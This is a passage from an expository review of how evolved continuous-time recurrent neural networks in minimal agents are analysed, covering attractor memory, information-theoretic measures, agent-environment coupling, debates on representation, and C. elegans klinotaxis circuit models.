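With no input, the circuit rests near one equilibrium in environment A and near the other in environment B. When it meets the first smell in A, its state moves to the nearer of the two equilibria for that smell, the mouth opens, and the positive reward leaves the state on the same side of the boundary between the two basins, the sets of states that lead to each equilibrium. If the environment has changed to B, the mouth still opens, but a negative reward follows and pushes the state across the boundary. When the first smell comes again, the circuit starts from the other side and keeps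 its mouth shut. The circuit stores what it has learned in the attractor it occupies, much as the earlier bistable neuron stored one bit.

Attractors alone cannot explain the switching, because the negative reward has to move the circuit from A to B and also from B to A. With that input held constant, the circuit has only one attractor. If the signal lasted long enough, the circuit would reach the same state from either side and always end up in the same environment's basin. Switching both ways therefore depends on the signal ending while the two paths are still apart. The second smell also leaves only one attractor, so a smell lasting much longer than the usual 10 time units should erase the memory. Phattanasri and colleagues lengthened the delays between signals, and the circuit still performed well. This is expected, because the circuit has two attractors during the delays, but it does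 not test the prediction about long smells.

Because the details of the path vary from trial to trial, the researchers also described the circuit's behaviour more simply. They recorded its state at the end of every smell and every reward, and these states fell into eight clusters. The moves between clusters form a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of conditions and a rule that gives the next condition from the current one and the input. All the successful fixed-weight circuits contained such machines. The machines differed, but each reduced to the same minimal one, so the evolutionary runs had reached a common solution at this level of description. The machine describes only normal operation. A cluster need not be an attractor, and the list of conditions gives no reason to expect that a long smell erases the memory.

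### When the weights can change

Phattanasri and colleagues then let the weights change during an agent's life. Under their rule, a connection strengthens when the outputs of its two neurons are similar and weakens when they differ by more than 0.5. Every run with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 with six neurons succeeded, although one might expect changeable weights to make learning easier to evolve.

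The best of these circuits scored about 95% on the ten-trial test. Its weights changed about as fast as its neurons and acted like extra neuron states rather than a long-term store. The average learning rate was 0.23 per time unit, fast enough for a weight between two neurons with equal outputs to cover nearly 90% of the distance to its maximum during a single smell. When the researchers limited the learning rate to 0.03, no run succeeded completely. The best agent from those runs could adjust to a change of environment in one direction but not back again.

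There were too few successful runs to conclude that changeable weights are a handicap in general, but the results show that an analyst who sees weights changing during learning cannot assume that the memory is stored in them. A direct test would be to freeze all the weights just after the agent has adjusted to a new environment and see whether it still acts correctly and can still switch back.

### Remembering a quantity that varies by degrees

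The food task requires a choice between two alternatives. Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer (2008), in *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, evolved fixed-weight networks to associate food with a temperature. When the temperature came from a discrete set of values, the most successful networks again behaved like finite state machines. When it could take any value in a range, the researchers could not extract a finite state machine. They instead extracted a continuous state machine, whose remembered state can vary by degrees.

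A small network could store a continuous quantity in a slow neuron. A neuron with a time constant of 75 and a resting state of zero keeps 59% of its state after 40 time units, whatever that state was. Larger values therefore stay larger than smaller ones, and the rest of the network can still respond to them differently. Separate equilibria cannot store a continuous quantity, because a network that settles into one of five equilibria can hold only five different values.

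A self-connection that almost cancels the leak has a similar effect. In a neuron with a self-weight of 4 and a net input of −2, the point where its two folds meet, a state that starts at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 (measured from the bias) is still at about 0.24, 0.42 or 0.62 after ten time constants. Without the self-connection, and with a resting state of zero, all three would fall below 0.0001 in that time. This memory needs fine tuning, because a self-weight slightly above 4 creates two attractors, and the stored values drift towards one or the other.

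Both of these neurons have only one equilibrium when the input is constant, so an analyst who only counted attractors would conclude that neither has a memory. For continuous quantities, the analyst must also measure how quickly different states converge, as well as where they end up.

Behaviour can give a first hint of whether a memory is discrete or continuous. Gallagher and Beer evolved agents that watch a falling object but lose sight of it as soon as they start to move. Two of three runs produced agents that could still reach roughly the right place. One seems to have memorised a set of positions. Its root-mean-square error was about 12.8 units on the six starting positions used in evolution and 15.4 on random ones. The other could also move to positions in between, and its errors on the same two tests were about 14.9 and 11.8. A plot of the agent's final position against the object's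 looks something like a staircase for the first agent and a slope for the second. The staircase does not prove that the memory is discrete, since the motor neurons might turn a continuous memory into a few standard movements. Gallagher and Beer left open where in the network either agent stores the location.

### Comparing two objects

Paul Williams and Beer studied a task in which the agent must both remember a quantity and use it. Two objects fall one after the other, and the agent should catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The agent should therefore catch a medium-sized second object on some trials and avoid it on others.

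This task also has a shortcut. If both sizes are drawn uniformly at random from the same range, an agent that ignores the first object and catches the second whenever it is smaller than average is right 75% of the time. In *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020) used a version that weakens this shortcut. Their networks receive two numbers in turn, and the second is always one unit above or below the first. Except near the ends of the range, the second number alone gives no information about the answer.

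Beer reports in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* that both "largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies" evolve for the falling-object task. A largely disembodied agent stores the first object's size in its network, while a strongly embodied one can store it in the position of its body.

A hypothetical agent could use its position to store the width of the first object. While that object falls, the agent moves sideways until the object just stops touching the ray that points straight up. The agent is then half the object's width from the line of the fall, or 15 units for an object 30 units wide. A second object falling along the same line touches the vertical ray if it is 36 units wide, because it extends 18 units to each side, but not if it is 24 units wide. The agent only has to avoid second objects that touch the ray and catch the others, so no neuron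 has to store the first object's width.

An experimenter could tell the two strategies apart by intervening after the first object has gone and before the second appears. If the agent stores size in its position, moving its body without changing its neural state should change its choice. If it stores size in its network, resetting the neurons without moving the body should disrupt its behaviour.

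In 2015 Beer and Williams analysed in detail one agent that watches the first object passively, so its network must hold the first object's size when the second object arrives. They applied frozen-input analysis at successive moments of the second object's fall. Early in the fall, the network has a single attractor, and its state moves towards it on every trial. Later a bifurcation leaves two attractors, and the state moves towards one on trials where the agent will catch the object and towards the other on trials where it will avoid it.

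One bistable neuron with a self-weight of 8 can illustrate how such a split compares two sizes. Suppose that a larger second object inhibits the neuron more strongly. This raises the output that the neuron must already have in order to switch on:

| Second object | Net input | Switches on if its output is already above |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.5 | 0.37 |
| Medium | −4 | 0.50 |
| Large | −4.5 | 0.63 |

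Suppose that the neuron's output when the second object arrives is 0.31 if the first was small, 0.44 if it was medium and 0.56 if it was large. The neuron then switches on exactly when the second object is smaller than the first. The first size sets the starting state, and the second sets the boundary that the state must exceed. The bistable neuron could not hold these values between the objects, because it would settle on or off, so something slower has to store the first size until the second object arrives.

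### Measuring what a neuron's state tells about an object

The split in the trajectories explains how the agent decides, but it doesn't show which neurons carry the first size, or how reliably. Beer and Williams used information theory for this. Its basic quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a size s and a neuron's output o, it is

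$$I(S;O) = \sum_{s,o} p(s,o)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,o)}{p(s)\,p(o)}$$

Here p(s,o) is the share of trials in which that size and that output occur together, and p(s) and p(o) are the shares in which each occurs at all. For example, suppose that an experimenter runs 100 trials and records whether a neuron's output is high or low just before the second object appears:

| First object | Output high | Output low |
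|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 10 |
| Small | 10 | 40 |

If the output were unrelated to size, each cell would contain 25 trials. Each of the two cells with 40 trials contributes 0.4·log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.271, and each of the two with 10 contributes about −0.132. The total is 0.28 bits. A neuron that was high for every large object and low for every small one would carry 1 bit, as would one that did the reverse. Even at 0.28 bits, guessing the size from the output in the table is right 80% of the time.

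Repeating the calculation at each moment shows where the information is as the trial proceeds. Candadai and Izquierdo did this for their version of the task and separated what the stimulus and the network each contributed. At first, only the stimulus supplied information about the first number, then the network did too. After the stimulus ended, the network was the only source, and it still held the information ten time units later, when the second number arrived.

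One can also calculate the information about the answer, which is whether the second object is smaller. In Candadai and Izquierdo's version, the first number alone gives no information about the answer, because the second is equally likely to be larger or smaller. The two numbers together give 1 bit. A neuron that carries information about the answer must therefore have received information about both numbers.

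But a neuron can carry information that the agent never uses. Even a neuron with no outgoing connections could produce the table above. Candadai and Izquierdo found that random networks, which could not do the task, contained about as much information about upcoming stimuli as evolved ones. The measures can also miss real connections. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) describes a test on simulated spiking neurons with known wiring. A measure of information transfer that allowed only for delays of one time step found 36% of the true connections, and a version that allowed for other delays found 73%.

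### Joining the two analyses

Information theory and dynamics describe the same neural activity in different ways. A network's attractors explain its trajectory in a single trial, whereas mutual information is defined only over many trials because it depends on how outputs vary across them. Its value also depends on which trials the experimenter chooses. If nine out of ten first objects are large, even a neuron that always indicates the size correctly carries only 0.47 bits, although the network's equations are the same.

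Beer and Williams connected the dynamical and information analyses by comparing their timing. One neuron carried the most information about relative size while the trajectories for catching and avoiding were furthest apart. In dynamical terms, the information appears then because the bifurcation pulls the two groups of trajectories towards different attractors, so the neuron's output differs between them. The information analysis adds which neuron shows the difference most clearly and how much of the decision one could read from it.

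The match can be looser because mutual information ignores the size of a difference. In a simulation without noise, a neuron whose output is 0.50 before every catch and 0.51 before every avoidance carries a full bit if both are equally common. This difference changes another neuron's input by only 0.1 through a weight of 10, which may not affect the agent's behaviour. Analysts usually group outputs into bins before calculating the information, so the bin width can determine whether such a neuron appears to carry the full bit or no information.

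An intervention can show whether the agent uses the information about the first object's size. Just before the second object arrives, the experimenter takes the neuron that seems to store this size and sets it to its state from a trial in which the first object was larger. If the agent relies on that neuron, it should now catch some second objects it would otherwise avoid, and the frozen-input analysis should predict which ones.

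## Separating the contributions of network, body and environment

What a network does depends on its body and environment as well as its wiring. The network's outputs move the body, the movement changes the sensor readings, and the readings determine which attractor the network approaches next. To explain the behaviour, an analyst has to find out what each part of this loop contributes. For example, an agent could store the size of the first object it encounters in the position of its body. Resetting a neuron would then change nothing, and an analyst who examined only the network would find no memory of the object.

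### Two coupled equations

Beer (1995) treated agent and environment as two dynamical systems, each of which sets parameters of the other:

$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = A\big(x_A;\,S(x_E)\big), \qquad \frac{dx_E}{dt} = E\big(x_E;\,M(x_A)\big)$$

x_A stands for all the agent's variables and x_E for all the environment's. The function S turns the environment's state into sensory input, and M turns the agent's state into motor effects. A and E are the laws by which the two systems change. Together, the equations describe one larger system with no outside input. The analyst chooses where to divide it. Someone who studies only the nervous system can let x_A contain the neurons' states and count the leg as part of the environment.

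Three tests alter this loop in different ways, and the results of each should be compared with the intact loop. Frozen-input analysis holds S constant, so the motor outputs no longer affect what the network senses. A replay test also cuts the loop but keeps the timing of the input, because the experimenter detaches the network from its body and feeds it sensor readings recorded during a normal trial. The third test changes the body, which alters S, M or E but not the neurons' equations.

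Without noise or a disturbance, a detached network that starts from its original state repeats its original output. The experimenter therefore has to disturb the network slightly and see whether the disturbance dies away, as with the playback of a single neuron's output.

A small example shows what can happen. Let a be the agent's deviation from its normal path and e the environment's, and suppose that

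$$\frac{da}{dt} = 0.2a - e, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = a - e$$

The eigenvalues of this pair are −0.4 ± 0.8i, so the coupled system is stable. If something pushes the agent off its path, no more than about 2% of the deviation is left after ten time units. During replay, the input follows the recording whatever the agent does, so e stays at zero and the first equation becomes da/dt = 0.2a. The same deviation then grows more than sevenfold in ten time units, because the recording, unlike the environment, cannot correct the agent's errors.

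### The same circuit in different bodies

Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, evolved a single circuit for two tasks, walking and chemotaxis (steering by the concentration of a chemical). The circuit walks in one body and steers towards the chemical in another with the same weights, so the difference in behaviour cannot come from the weights.

The one-neuron walker from earlier shows how this is possible. Its neuron turns on when the sensor reading is well above zero, turns off when it is well below, and otherwise keeps its previous state. Suppose the same neuron controls a cart on a rail instead of a leg, and the reading is positive when a chemical source lies to the right and negative when it lies to the left.

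| Body | Neuron on | Neuron off | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | Leg swings back, reading falls | Leg swings forwards, reading rises | Steps rhythmically |
| Cart | Moves right, reading falls | Moves left, reading rises | Travels to the source and hovers around it |
| Cart with its motor connections swapped | Moves left, reading rises | Moves right, reading falls | Flees from the source |

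Frozen-input analysis of the neuron gives the same result in all three rows, but the rows differ in how the body's movement changes the reading. In the first two, each state of the neuron leads to a reading that ends that state, whereas in the third it leads to a reading that sustains it.

A larger circuit can also behave differently in two bodies because they supply different ranges of input. For example, the two-neuron oscillator described earlier oscillates on its own when its input is near zero but settles to a steady state when the input is strong. It would therefore send a rhythm to a body that kept its input near zero and a steady command to one that kept it high. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an analyst could hold the input constant at several values that occur in each body and check whether the circuit still oscillates.

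An agent can follow a chemical gradient with no network at all. *Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) discusses oil droplets that move by themselves in an alkaline solution. A reaction at the droplet's surface sets up a flow inside it, and differences in acidity around the droplet determine its direction. Such droplets can find the shortest path through a maze if the chemical that attracts them is at the far end. An evolved agent that follows a gradient may also owe much of its success to its body and environment, so the analyst should test the same body with a much simpler network before attributing the behavior to the evolved one.

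### Finding a partner by touch

Another agent is also part of the environment, and it responds to what the first one does. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart studied this in people with a task called perceptual crossing. In *Perceptual crossing*, Auvray and Rohde (2012) describe the task as the simplest way to study live interaction. Two blindfolded people each move a cursor along a shared line joined at its ends, and feel a touch on one finger whenever the cursor crosses something. Each person can meet three things of equal size: the partner, a fixed object, and a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements at a distance. Of these, only the partner can feel the contact. Each person's task is to click when they meet the partner.

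About 70% of responses were correct. But people clicked about as often per contact with the shadow as per contact with the partner, so they could not tell the two apart by touch. They did well because they met the partner more often. When two people both turn back after a contact, they keep crossing each other. Someone who scans a shadow soon loses it, because its owner is still searching elsewhere and moves it away. About 33% of contacts were with the fixed object and 15% with the shadow, which leaves 52% for the partner. If people clicked equally often per contact, this difference alone would direct 78% of the clicks on moving things to the partner.

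In *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) evolved CTRNN agents for the same task. The line was 600 units long, and everything on it was four units wide. Each agent had four neighbouring touch sensors, up to five interneurons and two motor neurons, and its partner was an exact copy. The score was 1 − d/300 averaged over the trial, where d is the distance between the two agents.

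At first, evolution produced agents that stopped at whatever they touched. This worked if the agents met each other first, as they usually did, but failed if one stopped at the fixed object or a shadow. Di Paolo and colleagues then added a delay of 50 time steps between contact and sensation. This made agents overshoot whatever they touched and have to turn back, and evolution produced agents that scanned back and forth, much as people do. The researchers predict that people with longer delays between sensation and movement will make wider scans.

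The evolved agents quickly became good at leaving the shadow but had more trouble with the fixed object, although a motionless object seems easier to recognise. This is because an agent reverses after every contact. If its partner does too, the two keep meeting in the middle, and the resulting series of touches is very like the series from a fixed object. The main difference is the length of each touch. Two agents moving at equal speeds in opposite directions pass each other in half the time that either takes to pass a fixed object of the same width. The network sums its sensory input over a fairly long period, and a higher total makes the agent move on. When the researchers made the fixed object smaller, the agent mistook it for a partner.

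The partner therefore seems small only while both agents move in opposite directions. This cue exists only while two agents interact, so nobody could find it by studying one agent's network. Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that people use the same cue, but the finding led them to re-examine the human data. People had touched the fixed object about twice as often as the shadow, even though they rarely clicked on it.

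### Live partners and recordings

In experiments by Murray and Trevarthen, two-month-old infants interacted with their mothers over a live video link but became distressed when shown a recording of her from an earlier session. Some psychologists concluded that infants have an innate module for detecting whether a partner responds to them. Di Paolo and colleagues built a second model to test whether an agent needs such a module.

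Researchers evolved two populations of 20 agents and tested all 400 pairings. Each agent had ten neurons, six of them sensory, and moved between two walls. Agents in the first population earned points for crossing a live partner and for staying away from a replay of that partner's movements. Agents in the second only had to cross a live partner.

In live trials, the pair moved towards a wall. The first agent then kept edging away from the wall, and the second agent's scanning kept bringing it back. A recording of the second agent could not adjust its timing, so the first agent eventually moved past it and contact ended permanently. This happened even when the first agent began with the same position and neural state as in the recorded trial, because sensor noise gradually made its movements diverge from those in that trial. As the researchers increased the noise, live pairs kept crossing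 while contact with the recording broke down. The two linear equations above behave the same way.

These agents had evolved to move away from recordings, which limits what the result can show about infants. In *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) therefore evolved pairs only to coordinate. Each agent had three neurons and a single on/off sensor, which detected contact with its partner but not on which side. A pair scored highly if its last crossing was far from the start, so the agents had to find each other, settle on a common direction and travel without losing contact. Noise reversed 5% of the sensor readings. Over 150 trials with a live partner, the best pair averaged 268. When one agent instead met a recording of its partner's best trial, the average fell to 19.

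While the pair is travelling, the output of one neuron stays at 1, which leaves two motor neurons, whose self-weights are 1.0 and 2.3. Both weights are below 4, so these two neurons cannot oscillate with a constant input. They have one stable equilibrium when the agents touch and another when they don't. Without contact, the agent's rightward movement slows until its partner catches up. Contact speeds it up again until the two separate. The network's state moves toward one equilibrium and then the other but reaches neither. The rhythm therefore arises from the feedback loop between the two agents, as a reflexive walker's rhythm arises from the loop between network and leg.

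A live partner also moves away slightly at each contact, which keeps the two agents at a suitable distance. A recording can't react to contact, so each touch leaves the agents a little closer and makes the next one more likely. Eventually the live agent's neuron for rightward movement saturates and stops responding to touch. The agent then falls behind and heads the other way.

The score did not reward leaving a recording, so the breakdown is a side effect of how the pair coordinates. Infants may still have a module for detecting responsiveness, but their distress at a recording is weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest introducing controlled disturbances into interactions. If mutual adjustment holds an interaction together, people should recover from small disturbances with a live partner but not with a recording.

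### Does the circle-catching agent represent circles?

Beer applied similar reasoning to his circle-and-diamond agent. In his view, the distinction between the two shapes is not in the network alone but arises over time as the network, body and falling object interact. His results fit this view, since none of the neurons he examined acts as a circle detector and the agent's preference reverses at close range. He therefore explained the behaviour without saying that any internal state represents a circle. Several commentaries published with his paper discussed representation, including Bullock's *Making room for representation* (2004).

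The philosopher Clark accepted the analysis but doubted that it would extend to agents that know more. He imagined a child playing the circle-and-diamond task as a video game. She might make a wrong move and realise it at once, yet be unable to stop her hand. Because her judgement differs from her movement, he thought an explanation would probably need an inner state that represents the right answer. Beer's agent has no judgement separate from its actions, because one small network does everything. Clark also objected to Beer's conclusion that the agent keeps making and unmaking its decision. That conclusion seems to count a decision as real only once it can't be reversed, but people make firm decisions and later change them.

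These objections concern what the model leaves out, and an experiment could add some of it. The agent could be given an extra output neuron that has no effect on movement and rewarded for using it to signal which shape is falling. If the signal were sometimes right when the agent moved the wrong way, its judgement would have differed from its action. An analyst could then look for the states that control the signal and test whether they also influence movement.

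De Pinedo and Noble thought that Beer had not gone far enough. They agreed that nothing in the agent resembles a representation of a circle, but they traced the appeal of representations to an older assumption that thinking happens inside the head. In their reading, Beer kept part of this assumption, because he stopped talking about knowledge altogether when he found none inside the agent. They proposed to keep words such as "knowledge" and "meaning" but apply them to the agent and its environment together. We can then say that the agent distinguishes circles from diamonds without looking for a neuron that does so. Their proposal adds no predictions to Beer's account, so no experiment on the agent could favour one over the other.

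### Measuring representation

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, replaced the argument over words with a quantity. They define representation as the information that an agent's internal states carry about its environment beyond what its sensors currently carry:

$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

H(E | S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the environment E given the sensor readings S. H(E | S, M) is the uncertainty given both S and the agent's internal states M, which include its motor outputs. The difference between the two is zero for a camera because its image depends entirely on the light now reaching it.

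Their agent has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide, which fall diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid. It has four sensors with a two-unit gap in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block. The researchers described the world by four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, how wide it is and which way it is moving. They could then calculate R for each fact, and even for a single neuron. They evolved two kinds of network, an ordinary artificial neural network and one made of probabilistic logic gates. R rose over evolution in both, and agents also built up representations during their lifetimes.

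The definition is precise, but it includes more than most people would call a representation. In a CTRNN, a neuron stays partly active for a while after an object has left the ray that excites it. Its state then carries information that the sensor no longer does, so R is above zero even if the neuron is merely slow. Beer's agent depends on this kind of lag and would very probably have a positive R, but Beer could accept that and still deny that the agent represents circles.

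R can also be high when the internal state alone carries no information about the world. Suppose a block is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent moves left or right at random. Its sensor switches on if it has moved to the block's side. The internal state holds only the random choice of direction, so it is unrelated to the block's position. The sensor reading alone is also unrelated to it, but the two together determine exactly where the block is, so R is a full bit. Reporting the ordinary mutual information between E and M next to R would expose such cases, since that mutual information is zero here.

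Like the measures in the previous section, R does not show that the agent uses the information, but its rise during evolution suggests that the information is useful in this task.

### Describing and explaining

Some philosophers object that dynamical accounts describe behaviour without explaining it. According to Brancazio and Meyer, Kaplan and Craver hold that an explanation has to be causal and identify a mechanism that the model shares with the thing it models. Equations that reproduce an animal's movements would not be enough, since many different mechanisms could produce the same movements.

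The objection has some force against Beer's account of the two bundles of trajectories, which he called mainly descriptive. It is much weaker against the later stages of his analysis, where he correctly predicted the effect of cutting one connection. Identifying an agent's parts, describing what they do and predicting the effect of removing one gives a causal explanation of that agent on almost any definition.

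Beer's model of an agent that sorts circles from diamonds does not explain how any animal tells shapes apart, because nobody has shown that an animal has the same mechanism. Brancazio and Meyer reply that Beer's models are usually about a kind of behaviour, or a claim about what such behaviour requires, rather than a particular animal. If an agent with no circle detector can sort circles from diamonds, then sorting shapes does not require one. They add that a model can be informative about cognition without being cognitive itself. They don't count a droplet's movement through a maze as cognitive, because the droplet gains nothing from reaching the end, but it still shows how little finding a way through a maze requires.

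Brancazio and Meyer also defend a kind of explanation that accounts for a behaviour by the range of trajectories open to the agent and the forces that select one of them. They leave open whether cognitive science needs causal mechanisms as well. The studies of evolved agents suggest that it does, at least for researchers who want to intervene on a system. Beer's velocity field explains why the agent stops when it does, but he had to know the wiring to choose which connection to cut.

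Calling something a dynamical system does not explain it. Beer grants in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that this mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a theory of anything. Calling a network a dynamical system also does not rule out a computational description, because a network with smooth equations can still have separate states for a computation to use. The bistable neuron, for example, has a smooth equation and stores one bit.

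The food-learning circuit of Phattanasri and colleagues can be described both as a continuous dynamical system and as a finite state machine. The division into discrete states is not arbitrary, because the circuit's behaviour between signals depends on which of two basins of attraction its state is in, and frozen-input analysis can locate the boundary between them.

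## Analysing worm steering circuits built on a known wiring diagram

Models of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can use the worm's own wiring, whereas the networks analysed so far have no counterpart in any animal. Biologists have published a nearly complete list, known as the connectome, of the more than 7,000 connections between the worm's 302 neurons. The list shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. An evolutionary algorithm can search for values of these unknowns that make a simulated worm behave like a real one.

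Researchers have analysed these circuits mainly for klinotaxis, in which the worm gradually curves towards higher concentrations of a chemical such as salt. The bacteria it eats release salt, so a salt gradient can lead it to food. The worm also has a separate strategy of making sharp turns more often when the concentration is falling.

### Steering with a swinging head

The worm crawls on its side, bending alternately towards its back (dorsal) and its belly (ventral). Its main salt sensors are the neurons ASEL (left) and ASER (right). ASEL responds when the concentration rises and ASER when it falls. They are too close together to compare the concentrations on the worm's two sides, so the worm has to compare what it senses at different points of its head swing. If the concentration rises while the head points ventrally, the worm should turn ventrally, and if the same rise occurs half a cycle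 later, it should turn dorsally.

Izquierdo and Lockery explained in 2010 how a circuit could steer a worm, using evolved models with only two sensory and two motor neurons. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, found the same mechanism in larger circuits. The dorsal and ventral motor neurons receive a rhythmic input in opposite phases, and the neck bends in proportion to the difference between their outputs. A salt signal goes to both motor neurons equally but affects them differently because they are at different points on their S-shaped input-output curves.

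For example, suppose that each motor neuron has a bias of −3 and a rhythmic input that swings between −3 and 3. A rise in salt subtracts 1 from both inputs and a fall adds 1. If we ignore the neurons' time lags, the outputs at the moment of strongest dorsal bending are:

| Salt concentration | Dorsal output | Ventral output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| Rising | 0.269 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
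| Falling | 0.731 | 0.007 | 0.724 |

The ventral neuron is saturated, so almost all the change comes from the dorsal one. Half a cycle later their roles reverse. A rise therefore weakens the current bend and a fall strengthens it, whichever way the neck is bending.

For example, suppose the worm's heading swings 40° to either side of its overall direction of travel, and the salt concentration rises when the head is pointing furthest ventrally. The next swing would normally carry the heading 80° dorsally, but if the signal weakens the bend by 10%, the swing ends 8° short. The worm's path has rotated 8° towards the ventral side, where the concentration was higher. If the concentration instead rises when the head is pointing straight along the path, the signal weakens equal parts of a ventral and a dorsal bend, and the path doesn't rotate.

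The signal also has to end before a full 4.2-second cycle is over, because a signal that lasted the whole cycle would weaken both bends equally and cancel itself out. Izquierdo and Beer found that the change in bending lasts about half a cycle.

The motor neurons' bias is essential. With a bias of 0 in the example, the steady difference is 0.905, and a rise and a fall both reduce it to 0.863, so the worm would respond to both the same way. Centring a neuron's S-curve on its input, which helps evolution find a walking rhythm, would make this kind of steering impossible. The example works just as well with a bias of 3 and the signs of the salt signals reversed.

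### From 302 neurons to ten

Izquierdo and Beer searched the connectome for every path from the sensory neurons to the neurons that move the head and neck. With no restrictions, the paths included most of the nervous system:

| Paths included | Neurons |
|---|---|
| From all eight pairs of chemical sensors to all ten classes of head and neck motor neuron | 274 |
| The same, with at most five steps | 265 |
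| From ASE to the motor neurons called SMB | 267 |
| From ASE to SMB, with at most three steps | 23 |
| The same, counting only connections with at least two contacts | 10 |

Evidence from worms guided the choice of ASE and SMB neurons as the end points. Worms can still find salt after a laser has killed all their other chemical sensors of this type, as long as ASE survives. SMB neurons set the size of the worm's undulations, although nobody had tested their role in gradual turning. The three-step limit is the smallest that lets each sensory neuron reach every motor neuron.

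The ten remaining neurons are the two ASE cells, the AIY and AIZ pairs of interneurons, and four SMB cells. Experiments had already implicated AIY and AIZ in klinotaxis, so it is encouraging that the search found them without using that information. But almost all of the reduction comes from the limit on path length. Izquierdo and Beer argued for this limit because signals tend to degrade over long paths and because it was sensible to start with the most direct ones. They expected to add neurons when the circuit failed.

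The neurons obey the usual CTRNN equation with one extra term on the right-hand side:

$$\sum_k g_{ki}\,(y_k-y_i)$$

The extra term represents gap junctions, direct electrical connections that draw two neurons' states together. A larger g_ki draws them together faster. The two AIY cells share a gap junction, as do the two AIZ cells.

Evolution set 20 parameters, including the signs and strengths of the connections, the biases, and the period over which the sensory neurons compare concentrations. Izquierdo and Beer imposed the rest of the model, making the worm's body a point that moved at 0.022 cm per second, supplying the rhythm with a sine wave, and giving corresponding dorsal and ventral neurons the same parameters.

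### Twenty-seven good solutions

Each simulated worm started 4.5 cm from the peak of a salt gradient. Its score was 1 minus the ratio of its average distance from the peak over 500 seconds to its starting distance. Even a worm that moved straight to the peak would take about 205 seconds and score about 0.80. Of 100 evolutionary runs, 17 produced networks that scored below 0.5, and 27 produced networks that scored at least 0.75, close to this limit. Izquierdo and Beer analysed those 27.

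The score rewarded approaching the peak by any method, but the circuits evolved klinotaxis. The model worms turned towards the steepest increase in salt, and the size of the turn was proportional to the gradient across their path, as in real worms. They also made larger corrections when they were heading away from the peak, which nobody had looked for in real worms.

In the best circuit, AIYL responds to small changes in either direction, while AIYR, which has a strongly negative bias, responds only to large rises. AIZR receives its only chemical connection from AIYR, yet it also responds to falls because a gap junction links it to the other AIZ cell. Blocking that junction removed much of AIZR's range. Blocking the one between the AIY cells made almost no difference.

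To compare the 27 circuits, Izquierdo and Beer sorted the interneurons by how they respond to salt:

| Response to rises and falls | AIY cells | AIZ cells |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 6 | 0 |
| Responds only to rises or only to falls | 10 | 0 |
| Changes in the same direction for both | 12 | 0 |
| Changes in opposite directions | 26 | 54 |

In 25 of the 27 circuits, at least one AIY cell distinguished rises in salt from falls. The circuits formed three groups. In most circuits, the two AIY cells covered different parts of the range of salt changes. In the other two groups, either one cell or both covered the whole range. The motor neurons all used the mechanism described above, and most had self-weights below 4, so they responded smoothly instead of switching.

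These differences suggested experiments. Killing AIYL in some worms and AIYR in others should show which group real worms resemble. If one cell covers the whole range, losing that cell should severely impair steering, while losing the other should do no harm. Killing either AIZ cell should always impair steering. Blocking the AIZ gap junction should do more harm than blocking the AIY one, although Izquierdo and Beer noted that this experiment was not yet feasible.

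They also showed how to narrow down the unknown signs. The path from a sensory neuron to SMB has three chemical connections, each excitatory or inhibitory, which gives eight combinations of signs. A rise in salt has to push the motor neurons towards the saturated end of their range, so finding out which end is saturated would rule out four of the eight.

### Tracing information instead of signs

In *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) used mutual information to measure how much information each neuron's output carries about a change in salt concentration. They disconnected the circuits from the simulated environment and presented 2,200 different changes in concentration. In one test, the concentration changed in a single step. In another, it changed at a constant rate, which holds the sensory neurons' output constant,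 so any variation in the information that SMB carries must come from the rhythm.

Information took much the same route through all the circuits, even though their parameters varied widely. AIY combined the information about rises and falls in salt, usually with a strong difference between left and right. The AIZ gap junction then evened out this difference. SMB acted as a gate, carrying information about salt only at some phases of the head swing.

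Some of this consistency follows from the wiring. AIY is the only class that receives input from ASE, so in any successful circuit it has to pass on information about rises and falls. The wiring does not require the left and right AIY cells to differ, so their difference is better evidence of what evolution tends to find.

The consistency also arises partly because mutual information does not distinguish whether a neuron's output rises or falls with salt. Two circuits with opposite signs at AIZ may therefore look identical in this analysis, but a recording from a worm could rule one out.

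### A model with uneven wiring

The 2013 circuits had identical dorsal and ventral halves, whereas the worm's wiring is uneven. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, kept the uneven wiring and included more interneurons. They also modelled ASEL more realistically. In worms, this neuron responds to a rise either fully or not at all, and larger rises are more likely to trigger it. Of 300 evolved networks, 108 were counted as successful because they scored above 0.7 and reached the peak in more than half of the trials.

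All 108 networks used the same steering mechanism. They all belonged to one of the two groups found among the 2010 circuits, the one with strongly negative motor biases, as in the example above. The left dorsal motor neuron had a slightly more negative bias than the ventral one but received less inhibition, so the two sides had evolved to balance. The mechanism therefore does not depend on the symmetry that earlier modellers had imposed.

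Izquierdo and Beer's circuits needed both AIZ cells, but in Chen and colleagues' networks, AIZL was critical and AIZR hardly responded to salt. Killing AIZR alone in a worm would therefore test the two models against each other.

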